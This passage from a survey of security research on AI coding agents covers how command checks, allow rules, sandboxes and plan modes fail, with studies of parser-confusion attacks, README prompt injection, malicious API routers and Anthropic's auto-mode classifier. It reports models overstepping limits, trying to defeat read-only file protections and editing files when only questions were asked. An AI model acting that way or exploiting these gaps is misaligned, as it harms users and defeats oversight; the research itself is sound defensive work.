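| Qwen Code | 21 | 47 | 3 | 53 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Continue | 2 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 7 | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Cline's last two figures come from its standard check, which did not use the common policy, so they are not comparable with the rest.

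Every check allowed some of the 55 argument cases, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. A vendor could fix every parsing error and still leave most of these cases open. Of the 968 attacks, many of which depend on confusing a parser, Mistral Vibe allowed 0.9% and Codex CLI 2.1%, while Roo Code, Cline and Qwen Code each allowed more than 40%. Yet Mistral Vibe approved 20 of the argument cases and Codex CLI 39. An early version of ShellPlan that lacked rules about arguments allowed 32.

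Continue did best on the argument cases, which fits its result in the GuardFall survey. It also stopped to ask about 18 of the 161 harmless commands, whereas the checks in Roo Code, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each interrupted six or fewer. Codex interrupted the most. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex treats it as one command, which is unlikely to match a rule that allows a single program. This protects against parsing tricks but also interrupts a lot of ordinary work.

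Li also tried a looser policy, with a broad list of allowed programs and a denylist for dangerous ones. Qwen Code then allowed 87.0% of the 968 attacks, and OpenCode's approval rate rose from 9.3% to 36.4%. These approval rates may overstate violations because Li kept the set of attacks that were active under the read-only policy, and some of them may do nothing that the looser policy forbids.

### Codex CLI's allow rules and its sandbox

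A sandbox should make gaps in a command check matter much less, and Codex's read-only sandbox did when Li tested it on its own. Li ran all 55 argument cases, the 33 advisory attacks and 28 commands aimed at project files inside it, and none made a lasting change to any monitored file.

Li then tested a configuration that a cautious user might well choose. The user starts Codex in read-only mode, adds allow rules for standard inspection programs to avoid constant prompts, and forbids a program that creates files. Of the 55 argument cases, 39 matched an allow rule, and Codex runs matching commands without a sandbox. With no rules, the sandbox would have applied to all 55.

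Li derived the figure of 39 from the rules that matched and did not run all 39 commands in live sessions. Li confirmed the behaviour by running five commands with each of two models. Codex did not start a sandbox in any of the ten runs, and all ten had the forbidden effect. In one test, an allowed text-editing program started the program that the user had forbidden.

The result for the sandbox alone covers only lasting file changes, but 18 of the 55 cases involve launching another program. A read-only sandbox limits what that program can change, but Li did not score whether the program started.

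Li lists the loss of the sandbox as a defect, but OpenAI had documented it at least six months earlier. According to a copy of *Rules* from May 2026, an allow rule means Codex will run the command "outside the sandbox without prompting". OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* presents this as a convenience for common, benign commands, with examples that look up information on GitHub or in a server cluster. Those lookups need a network connection that a sandbox may block, so there is a sensible reason to run them outside it.

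An allow rule in Codex both stops approval prompts for a program and removes its sandbox. OpenAI documents this exception, so it is not a bypass in the sense used here, but the design is still hazardous because a user may want to stop the prompts and keep the sandbox. The rule also matches only the beginning of a command, so it covers any arguments that follow, including ones that write files.

Users can create such a rule without opening a configuration file. When someone adds a command to the allow list in Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves the rule for future sessions. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. A rule accepted during ordinary coding could therefore remove the sandbox from the same command in a later read-only session. Four days before Li reported the problem to OpenAI, Bolin's *Inside the Codex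 sandbox* (2026) described Codex as enforcing the file and network limits that users control. A user who had selected read-only mode and forgotten an old rule would have expected more protection from that description than Codex provided.

Launching a forbidden program is harder to excuse. OpenAI states that the most restrictive rule applies when several match, and Codex splits simple chains of commands so that an allowed command does not let a forbidden one through. But Codex checks the rules only against the words of each command. In Li's test, the forbidden program was named inside an argument, where the deny rule did not apply, and the allow rule had already removed the sandbox that would have limited the damage.

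Li recommends that approval never loosen a sandbox's restrictions. An allow rule would then only skip the approval prompt, and a command that needed the network would require a separate permission.

In a test of Codex's mode for editing inside the project, with no allow rules in effect, Codex's built-in classifier rated 954 of the 968 attacks as safe to run without confirmation. The sandbox still prevented all 968 from changing the monitored files outside the project. It left ordinary project files writable by design.

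Li also found a flaw that no command check could have stopped. When Codex started in an untrusted project, its startup routine ran code specified in the project's settings, outside the sandbox and before the model's first turn. Li withheld the details until OpenAI could fix the flaw.

### Trials with real models

A check can approve a bad command in a laboratory test even if no model proposes that command. Li therefore ran the complete command-line version of each agent with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompts asked directly for the test commands. These runs show whether a forbidden effect can happen when the agent uses a real model, but they do not measure how often it happens in normal use.

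Each model also went through 28 control trials, ten in which the agent should have run a harmless command and 18 in which it should have refused or contained a forbidden one. All 56 controls came out as expected. Without them, a successful attack might have meant only that Li had forgotten to turn a restriction on.

In trials of seven products with restrictions configured, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Li tested Continue separately because its setting for unattended runs allows shell commands by default.

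| Agent and restriction | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Why the other trials failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, read-only with allow rules | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None failed |
| OpenCode, allow and deny rules | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | The model refused twice |
| Roo Code, allow and deny rules | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | The model refused once |
| Cline, plan mode | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | The model refused three times |
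| Gemini CLI, deny rules | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None failed |
| Qwen Code, allow and deny rules | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | The check blocked one command with each model |
| Mistral Vibe, allow and deny rules | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | The check asked for approval twice |

Cline's plan mode is the only plan mode in these trials. In the controls, its guard blocked plain requests to delete or create a file. In the attack trials, it approved commands that looked like inspection but contained another command, which the shell also ran. With the DeepSeek model, the attack succeeded in 1 of 4 trials, but the model issued no shell command in the other three, so they did not test the guard. The guard failed in all five attack trials in which it had a command to check. Five trials is a small sample, and Li chose commands that were likely to get through, so the guard's failure rate on ordinary planning commands could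 be much lower.

The same distinction changes the overall comparison between the models. Six of the DeepSeek model's nine misses were refusals by the model, and Qwen Code's check blocked a seventh command. In the other two, the model wrapped the test command in another command that Mistral Vibe did not recognise, so Vibe referred it to the user. A more cautious model reduced the harm, but an agent's maker cannot count on that if users can choose a different model.

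Li also planted instructions in a project's README file, which is closer to a real prompt injection. OpenCode carried out the attack in 4 of 4 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2 of 4 with the DeepSeek model. Roo Code did so in 5 of 5 trials with Luna and 1 of 5 with the DeepSeek model. The models thus followed planted text at least sometimes, though six combinations of attack and model failed even under these favourable conditions.

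The headline claim is that all 16 pairings of agent and model produced forbidden effects. Two of those pairings used Continue in its documented permissive setting, where no restriction failed. Only the other 14, across seven products, are evidence about restricted modes.

### Running only the plan that was checked

ShellPlan, Li's design for removing the shell's second parse, handles a command in three stages:

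1. **Compile.** It parses the text once into a plan, a tree of individual programs with their arguments and redirections. It accepts only a limited part of Bash's language and refers anything else to the user.
2. **Check.** Every program in the tree, including nested ones, must be on the list. For 20 common utilities, ShellPlan also has a specification of the permitted options and the permitted number of arguments. A text program that could treat a second file name as its output, for example, may receive only one.
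3. **Run.** ShellPlan fills in any variables, checks the resulting arguments again, and asks the operating system to start each program directly. No shell takes part.

The specifications in the second stage resemble the allowlist of options that Anthropic introduced after RyotaK's report. The third stage differs more from Claude Code, which still passes the approved text to Bash. Because the third stage uses no shell, it is easier to satisfy Joshi's rule that a harness may run a command without asking only if it parses the command exactly as the shell will.

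ShellPlan has extra checks for Git, because a project's Git settings can name programs for Git to start. Before running a Git command, it reads the settings of every repository in the project and proceeds only if every setting is on an allowlist. It also refuses to start any program stored inside the project.

### What the guarantee covers

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. Under the first, *single interpretation*, if ShellPlan refuses a command, none of the programs in it start. If ShellPlan approves the command, every process it starts is either a program that passed all the checks or one of a few fixed probes that ShellPlan uses to run those checks. No part of the original text reaches a shell. The proof uses induction on the height of the tree. A nested plan is always smaller than the plan that contains it, so the claim holds for a plan if it holds for all smaller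 ones.

Under the second theorem, *effect containment*, if every program in an approved plan has a specification, the only files that change are approved output targets, temporary files from sorting, and an index that Git refreshes when reporting a project's status. Under a read-only policy, the only approved output target is the null device, which discards whatever it receives.

Effect containment assumes that the attacker controls only files inside the project and text that the agent reads, so system programs and the user's own settings are trustworthy. It also assumes that the specified utilities behave as their specifications describe. Li tested part of this second assumption by checking whether 1,213 options consumed the next word of the command as ShellPlan expected, and found no mismatches in the final version. In 765 runs with permitted Git settings, no unexpected program started.

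The containment theorem does not cover package managers and test runners, because they execute the project's own code, and no list of permitted options can describe what that code will do. This is a serious gap for planning agents, which often need to run tests. A user can still allow a test runner, but must then rely on a sandbox for protection.

### Blocked attacks and interrupted work

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 active attacks. Li also compared it with other defences in a benchmark of ten models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and some much smaller ones. Each model had nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. No user was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate referred to the user failed.

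| Defence | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Typical time spent checking, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's check | 56 | 84 | 2 ms |
| A reviewing model | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 ms |

None of the 90 attempts succeeded, and Li's 95% confidence interval puts the true success rate at no more than about 4%. In another benchmark with different attacks, ShellPlan again stopped all 250, whereas 146 succeeded without a gate.

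Most of the drop in completed runs came from four of the ten harmless tasks, in which Li deliberately told the model to use shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Agents without a gate completed all 40 runs of these tasks, and agents under ShellPlan completed 25 by finding another way. On the other six, which were ordinary development tasks, agents completed 53 of 60 runs without a gate and 49 with ShellPlan, a difference small enough to be chance.

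The effect on harmless tasks also depended heavily on the model. The six stronger models completed every ordinary task under ShellPlan and 56 of their 60 harmless tasks overall. The four smaller models went from completing 33 of 40 to 18 of 40. After a refusal, a model can still finish the task if it rephrases the command or uses a file-reading tool, and the smaller models were evidently worse at this.

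The reviewing model completed 13 more harmless tasks than ShellPlan, but six attacks succeeded and it added a noticeable delay. ShellPlan is preferable for an unattended agent that can reach valuable files. A developer who is present and working on a project with backups might reasonably prefer the reviewing model because it interrupts less. Li used only one reviewing model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a better one could change this comparison.

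ShellPlan did worse at avoiding interruptions in recorded sessions from real agents. Li fixed the predictions in advance and then replayed 60 sessions, in which ShellPlan would have interrupted about four in ten read-only steps. In 48 of them, from agents working on a standard set of programming problems, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%), slightly more than Codex's check did. In the other 12, from the agent OpenHands, it admitted none of 108, because OpenHands began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan cannot yet handle. Changing folders and one unlisted program for numbering lines caused 90% of the interruptions across all 60 sessions, so two fairly small additions would remove most of them.

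ShellPlan is also unsuited to the work that follows planning. When writing to the project was enabled, it permitted only 2 of 20 ordinary changes to project files under one policy and 4 of 20 under another. This matters little in a read-only mode, where the agent should not make such changes.

Running programs without Bash may produce different output than Bash would. In all 343 comparisons from the first group of recorded sessions, the outputs matched exactly. In a larger collection of shell commands written by people, Li found one real mismatch, in which ShellPlan approved a harmless command and printed an incomplete result. An agent that received such output would have no warning that anything was missing and could draw a wrong conclusion about the code.

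Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI, with Codex's own shell tool disabled. Five read-only attacks that had succeeded on the standard version now failed, and the four controls still behaved correctly.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The reference policy, which Li chose, is stricter than what most vendors promise. An inspection program violates it by starting any unlisted program, even if no file changes. A vendor could fairly object that its check was never meant to prevent this. That objection is weaker where a file changed, or where a program ran although the user had explicitly forbidden it.

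The percentages describe Li's attack sets and are not failure rates for daily use. Li chose the 55 argument cases because each one makes a permitted program do something forbidden. An agent that approved 41 of them might approve one such command in thousands of real ones, or none. The figures are more useful for comparing checks and locating faults, although another researcher's selection could change how the checks rank.

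ShellPlan's perfect scores are weaker evidence than the vendors' poor ones, because a single approved attack proves that a hole exists, while a clean result shows only that no attack in this set got through. Li built both the attacks and the defence, and could write specifications for exactly the utilities that the attacks used. Some tests went beyond the main sets, including 207 active attacks that several models devised, and ShellPlan admitted none of them. But Li's own audits had found eight security faults in one earlier version and six in the next. When writing to the project is enabled, the final version still fails to recognise certain disguised Git folders. Outside researchers may well find other flaws.

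All the tests ran November 2026 versions of the agents on Linux with Bash 5.2. Inspection programs on a Mac often accept different options, so the holes and the specifications might differ there.

On 22 November 2026, Li privately reported the new defects to OpenAI, Google, Mistral, the projects behind Qwen Code, OpenCode and Cline, and the maintainers of the shared parser. The reports started a 90-day disclosure period, which ends on 20 February 2027. Li is withholding the exact inputs for the unpatched flaws until a fix is available, so outsiders cannot yet repeat those parts of the study.

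OpenAI had made no known public reply by early December, and it is unclear whether the other vendors had responded. Codex CLI 0.172.0 came out on 24 November, two days after the report. oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, mentions that resumed unattended sessions now recover their saved sandbox permissions, but lists no change to allow rules. A summary could omit a security fix, and two days would have been very little time to write one. The maintainers of Roo Code and Continue, two archived projects, received only courtesy notices.

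## Tests of whole agents under a restriction

Even a flawless command check can fail to protect a user, because the agent may be able to act in ways that bypass the check. Several studies from the second half of 2026 therefore tested complete agents, or a complete policy system, under a restriction.

### Replies altered on the way to the agent

Many developers connect their coding agent to a model through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. The router can read and change everything that passes through it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 routers, nine of which inserted malicious tool calls into models' replies.

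To test how agents handle a reply that contains a harmful tool call, the researchers recorded ordinary runs of three bug-fixing tasks. They then replayed the recorded replies to the agent, altering one reply in each run to include a harmful call. They wrote 400 of these calls by hand: 277 shell commands, 74 file creations and 49 edits. They used each call in all three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

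No tested configuration denied any injected call. The tests covered plan, accept-edits, auto and bypass modes in Claude Code, Auto and Full Access in Codex, Auto-review and Run Everything in Cursor, and Plan and Build in OpenCode.

The harmful call entered the reply after the model had finished writing it, so only the harness could stop it, whether or not the model followed the restriction. With each of four models behind Claude Code in bypass mode, the harness ran every injected call. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of Claude Code's plan mode to its read-only rule existing only in the prompt, which Ronacher and eyesofish had also found. In modes with a reviewing model, the review requests passed through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

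The zeros are weaker evidence about other kinds of barrier, such as sandboxes. Fu and colleagues counted a call as stopped only if the agent denied it before it ran, so if Codex's sandbox let a command start and then kept it from doing damage, that still counted as a failure.

Two of the results are also puzzling. Claude Code's accept-edits mode normally asks before most shell commands, and OpenCode's plan mode had a rule against edits that should have stopped at least some of the 123 injected edits and file creations. Fu and colleagues don't explain either result or how their set-up handled calls that would have prompted the user. By contrast, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, reports that Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex's sandbox remained effective in the default and edit-accepting modes.

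The study dates from July 2026, so its Claude Code runs probably came before Anthropic tightened plan mode. The current block on edits should stop an injected edit regardless of its source. An injected shell command could still run where a model reviews commands, because a malicious router could change the result of the review. Anyone who uses plan mode through a router therefore has to trust the router about as much as they trust the agent.

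Fu and colleagues also tried two extra protections in Claude Code. An allowlist of network addresses and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the injected calls. A reviewing model with its own direct connection stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and on how well the router disguised the change. The injected calls lowered the task completion rate by only about 1 to 7 percentage points, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

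### Actions that a check cannot see

Even with honest replies, a check can apply a rule only to the information it receives. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) measured this limit in Oathpost, Shaw's own system for comparing an agent's tool calls with an operator's policy. Oathpost can intercept a call in a wrapper inside the agent's program, at a gateway in front of an MCP tool server, at a proxy on the network, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four interception points use the same decision service.

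Shaw prepared 1,540 cases, most of them generated automatically, and used the wrapper's decisions as the baseline. Other interception points often could not pass on all the details of a case, but when they could, they produced the same decision as the wrapper, for the same reasons.

| Interception point | Cases with the same decision as the wrapper | Cases it could not carry | Of those, due only to the test set-up |
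|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 |

The last column matters because most of the gap at the gateway and the hook came from how Shaw's tests drove them. The rest comes from limits of the product. For example, none of the three points passes on the expiry time of a caller's credentials, so a rule about expiry can never take effect there.

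In real use, a call goes ahead even when a detail needed to check it is missing. For example, if a policy allows connections only to listed hosts but the gateway does not report a call's destination, the decision service treats the rule as not applicable. It then allows the call, even though the system has accepted the operator's restriction.

In the five cases missing from the hook's row, a defect made the hook misjudge the size of a tool call's input, and it never consulted the decision service. In sessions set to refuse calls when there was no decision, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. Under the default setting, it did not stop the call, so only the coding agent's own permission system could still block it.

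Shaw tested one unreleased product without a real coding agent, so the counts do not apply to Claude Code or Cursor. But the underlying problem also occurs in commercial products, as Antigravity's built-in file search showed.

*guardscope* (2026) describes a way to measure whether an action reaches a control. The method first predicts from source code which of 15 kinds of action the control can check. It then runs a fixed set of tasks and compares the control's log with records from the operating system's kernel, classifying every action as checked, bypassed or prevented. The kernel records are essential because the control's log can't include actions that never reached the control.

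Fei, Fei and colleagues showed in *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) that a guarantee can hold for each decision and still fail over a whole run.

Tests of single calls can also miss faults that appear when a session is resumed. In all three resume tests in *Ring-0 by Default*, the resumed session did not inherit the earlier permission mode. This is harmless if the earlier mode was permissive, but it could lift plan mode's restriction, as the Claude Code fault fixed in August did.

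### Whether a model respects a read-only barrier

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied the model's choices, which Fu and colleagues had excluded from their experiment. Models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently, so Lim and Neo started from real coding sessions in a public dataset. They cut each session off partway through. A second model, the auditor, then played the user and made up the results of tool calls, while the model under test wrote the agent's side for up to three exchanges.

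The tests used the same 100 sessions for each of three models and three scenarios, which gave 900 audits. In one scenario, the user asked for a feature that required changing a particular file, and the agent's attempt to edit that file returned an error saying it was read-only. A judge model then marked whether the agent had tried to get past the protection, whether or not it succeeded.

With no stated rule about read-only files, the three models tried to get past the barrier in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The user had asked for the change, and the agent could have taken the error for a misconfigured file, so these attempts weren't clear disobedience. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the 100 sessions with a project instruction that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never crossed the barrier, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did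 in 13 sessions.

A written rule can thus change behaviour a great deal, though how much depends on the model. Finding no violations in 100 sessions does not show that a model never breaks the rule, because a model that broke it in 3% of sessions would still have about a 5% chance of that result.

In another scenario, which resembles an ask mode without enforcement, the simulated user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31.

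A human reviewer checked the judge on ten audits per scenario without seeing its verdicts. In the read-only file scenario, two transcripts were too unclear to decide, and the reviewer agreed with the judge on the other eight. In the question scenario, they agreed on seven of ten. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the reviewer did not count as an edit. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of the flagged question sessions would count as edits. The judge's stricter standard fits a product like Cursor's Ask mode better, since that mode is supposed to make no edits of any kind.

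The sessions seem to have been convincing. When another judge compared transcripts with real ones, it picked the continued sessions as the more realistic in 42% of comparisons, the original sessions they came from in 43%, and tests that the auditor built from scratch in 29%. In five of the 900 audits, a model said something that might have meant it suspected a test.

The harness was the least realistic part of the test. Lim and Neo gave the models a short imitation of Claude Code's instructions, and the errors did not come from a real file or permission system. The rates therefore describe what these models attempt, and a real harness might have stopped some of the attempts. None of the three models was a Claude model, although every session came from Claude Code. The auditor and judges were from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's results.

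*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests shipped coding agents to compare a file of written rules with an enforcement gate. It bases every verdict on records that the agent could not change, such as request logs and file changes, and treats the agent's reports about its own conduct only as claims. This avoids the errors of a judge model, but it works only when crossing a boundary leaves a trace in the records.

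### What tighter policies cost

Restrictions can lower an agent's task performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one of four agents' task scores fell by a third when the agent had to follow the rules file, while the other three scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much limits enforced by the operating system hinder agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. At the third, it still ran as an ordinary user, but could reach only listed internet addresses and write only to a small set of folders. Nobody told the agent about the limits, so it discovered them when an action failed.

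Under the strictest policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in task completion, at 7.1 percentage points, but the largest cost increase, at 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in completion, at 18.3 points. Costs rose by 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks required something that the strictest policy forbade. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights at the second level, where success was already down to 66.9%.

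The agents rarely gave up, and most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely with GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent worked around the restriction, for example by compiling a tool it could no longer download. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but an equally persistent agent could get around a restriction that blocks only some routes.

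The figures do not transfer directly to plan mode, because the tasks involved building and changing things and the working folder stayed writable throughout. They are a better guide to the drawbacks of a setting like Antigravity's Secure Mode. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

### Checks for a restricted mode

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* turns many of these problems into tests that a developer can run. Joshi proposes trying to write to every protected location with every tool in every mode, and requires a refusal each time. The studies above, together with Li's tests of command checks, have carried out some of Joshi's checks:

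| Check | Who has carried it out |
|---|---|
| Try to write to every protected location with every tool in every mode | Fu and colleagues in part, with three tools and ten configurations, but only one overall rate for each configuration |
| Vary the approved commands slightly and confirm that no variant runs without a prompt | Li in part, with a different set of commands |
| Try to get around the sandbox's limits from inside it | Davidovich and colleagues in part, with automatic probes before every run |
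| Run a set of ordinary tasks after each security change | Davidovich and colleagues, at each level of restriction |
| Confirm that an unattended agent refuses anything that needs approval | Joshi, whose own harness passed |
| Plant faults to prove that the tests can detect them | Shaw, on Oathpost |

The last check guards against tests that pass whatever happens. Shaw's tests caught every injected fault that could change a result, but missed 73 of 149 small changes to the code at the interception points. Some of the 73 had no effect on behaviour, so fewer than 73 were real misses.

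Running ordinary tasks is just as necessary. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review, but tests of everyday work then showed that some sessions could no longer read their own project's settings.

Joshi's list also covers the Stop button, often the last way a user can halt an agent when a restricted mode fails. In Joshi's harness, a command ran to completion after a stop request in all three runs, although the harness had immediately reported it as aborted.

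None of these studies completed the first check for a commercial plan mode. That check requires trying the editing tools, the shell, outside tool servers and subagents separately in each mode, and publishing the result for every combination. A single overall rate would hide a gap like the one OpenCode's subagents exposed.

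## Trials of a classifier in place of approval prompts

When a command check cannot determine whether a command is safe, it usually asks the user, so the protection depends on the user's answer. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier model decides on most of the actions that would otherwise raise a prompt. The classifier also reviews planning commands by default, so its mistakes affect plan mode too.

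### How people treat approval prompts

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. People mostly reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates measure different judgments. Still, with that many rejections, users are evidently reading at least some of the plans.

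Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had one for shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming-language interpreter, which amounts to allowing any command.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Under Anthropic's current rules, plan mode's blocks do not apply in a terminal session that starts this way. This documented exception could affect many planning sessions, unless people who bypass permissions rarely plan.

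### How the classifier decides

Claude Code sends only some actions to the classifier. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents the following order for auto mode, in which the first matching step applies:

1. The user's own deny, ask and allow rules settle most of the actions they match. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory go ahead without review, apart from writes to a few protected files.
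3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a one-word verdict and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model considered the same material again and reasoned in writing before it decided. The second stage removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through, as Anthropic's tests showed:

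| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting its history.

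The classifier has to infer consent from the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for its action. It also removes the results of tool calls so that text planted in a file or web page does not reach the classifier directly.

The user's messages strongly influence the classifier's decisions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege different defences leave open to an agent, tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic does not release the classifier separately. When the user's message contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call tested.

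Removing tool results also hides useful information from the classifier, such as what an earlier command printed or what a script contains if the agent did not write it during the session. Anthropic has since restored some of this information. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any such work and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code to it. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions, but it only adds a warning to the text that the agent reads.

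Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's server now does the review in many sessions, and in those sessions Claude Code denies any action on which the server returns no verdict.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode*, 2026) as a research preview for the Team plan. In its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company still recommended using it in isolated environments.

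The first outside test followed within two weeks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) used 128 prompts for server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority went ahead, partly because 36.8% of all the changes were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. The classifier reviewed the other 160 changes, allowing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

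The test was deliberately hard, and Ji and colleagues do not regard its results as contradicting Anthropic's 17% figure. The more lasting finding is that when a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. The harness now blocks such edits in plan mode, which closes a gap that remains in ordinary auto mode.

Over the following months Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones had worked. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on further attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss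 rate fell from 12% to 7%.

In July, Anthropic returned doubtful planning commands to the classifier after six days of asking users to approve them. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. People who had chosen another starting mode kept it, though they might see a one-time prompt to switch. Version 2.1.283 had extended the default to the remaining plans by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

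### One dangerous command among routine ones

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval caused no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode was tested on the same commands.

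The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other allowed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 between them, only six more than the classifier alone, and missed the other 110.

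The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this sort of fatigue can make a guard less safe if it asks more often, because each question uses up some of the attention a person may need for a later one.

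The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be chance, but Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the trial, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March comes from an earlier version and from work by Anthropic's own staff, and the 31.9% from Ji and colleagues comes from deliberately ambiguous tasks. The classifier issued a denial in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that is an Anthropic customer. Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but the figure does not separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

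The testers' own projects were not at risk, and people may read more carefully when theirs are. How the prompts are presented also seems to matter a good deal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, and a reviewing model did no better. In Anthropic's trial, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants had an easier job in some ways, because the prompts described actions such as spending money or deleting something, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one.

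The commands in Anthropic's trial were also clearly dangerous. An agent that oversteps on its own usually does something that looks like reasonable problem-solving, which is harder to catch.

The trial is even weaker evidence about plan mode, because a command that rewrites one line of source code may be safe and still violate the mode's rule against changing files.

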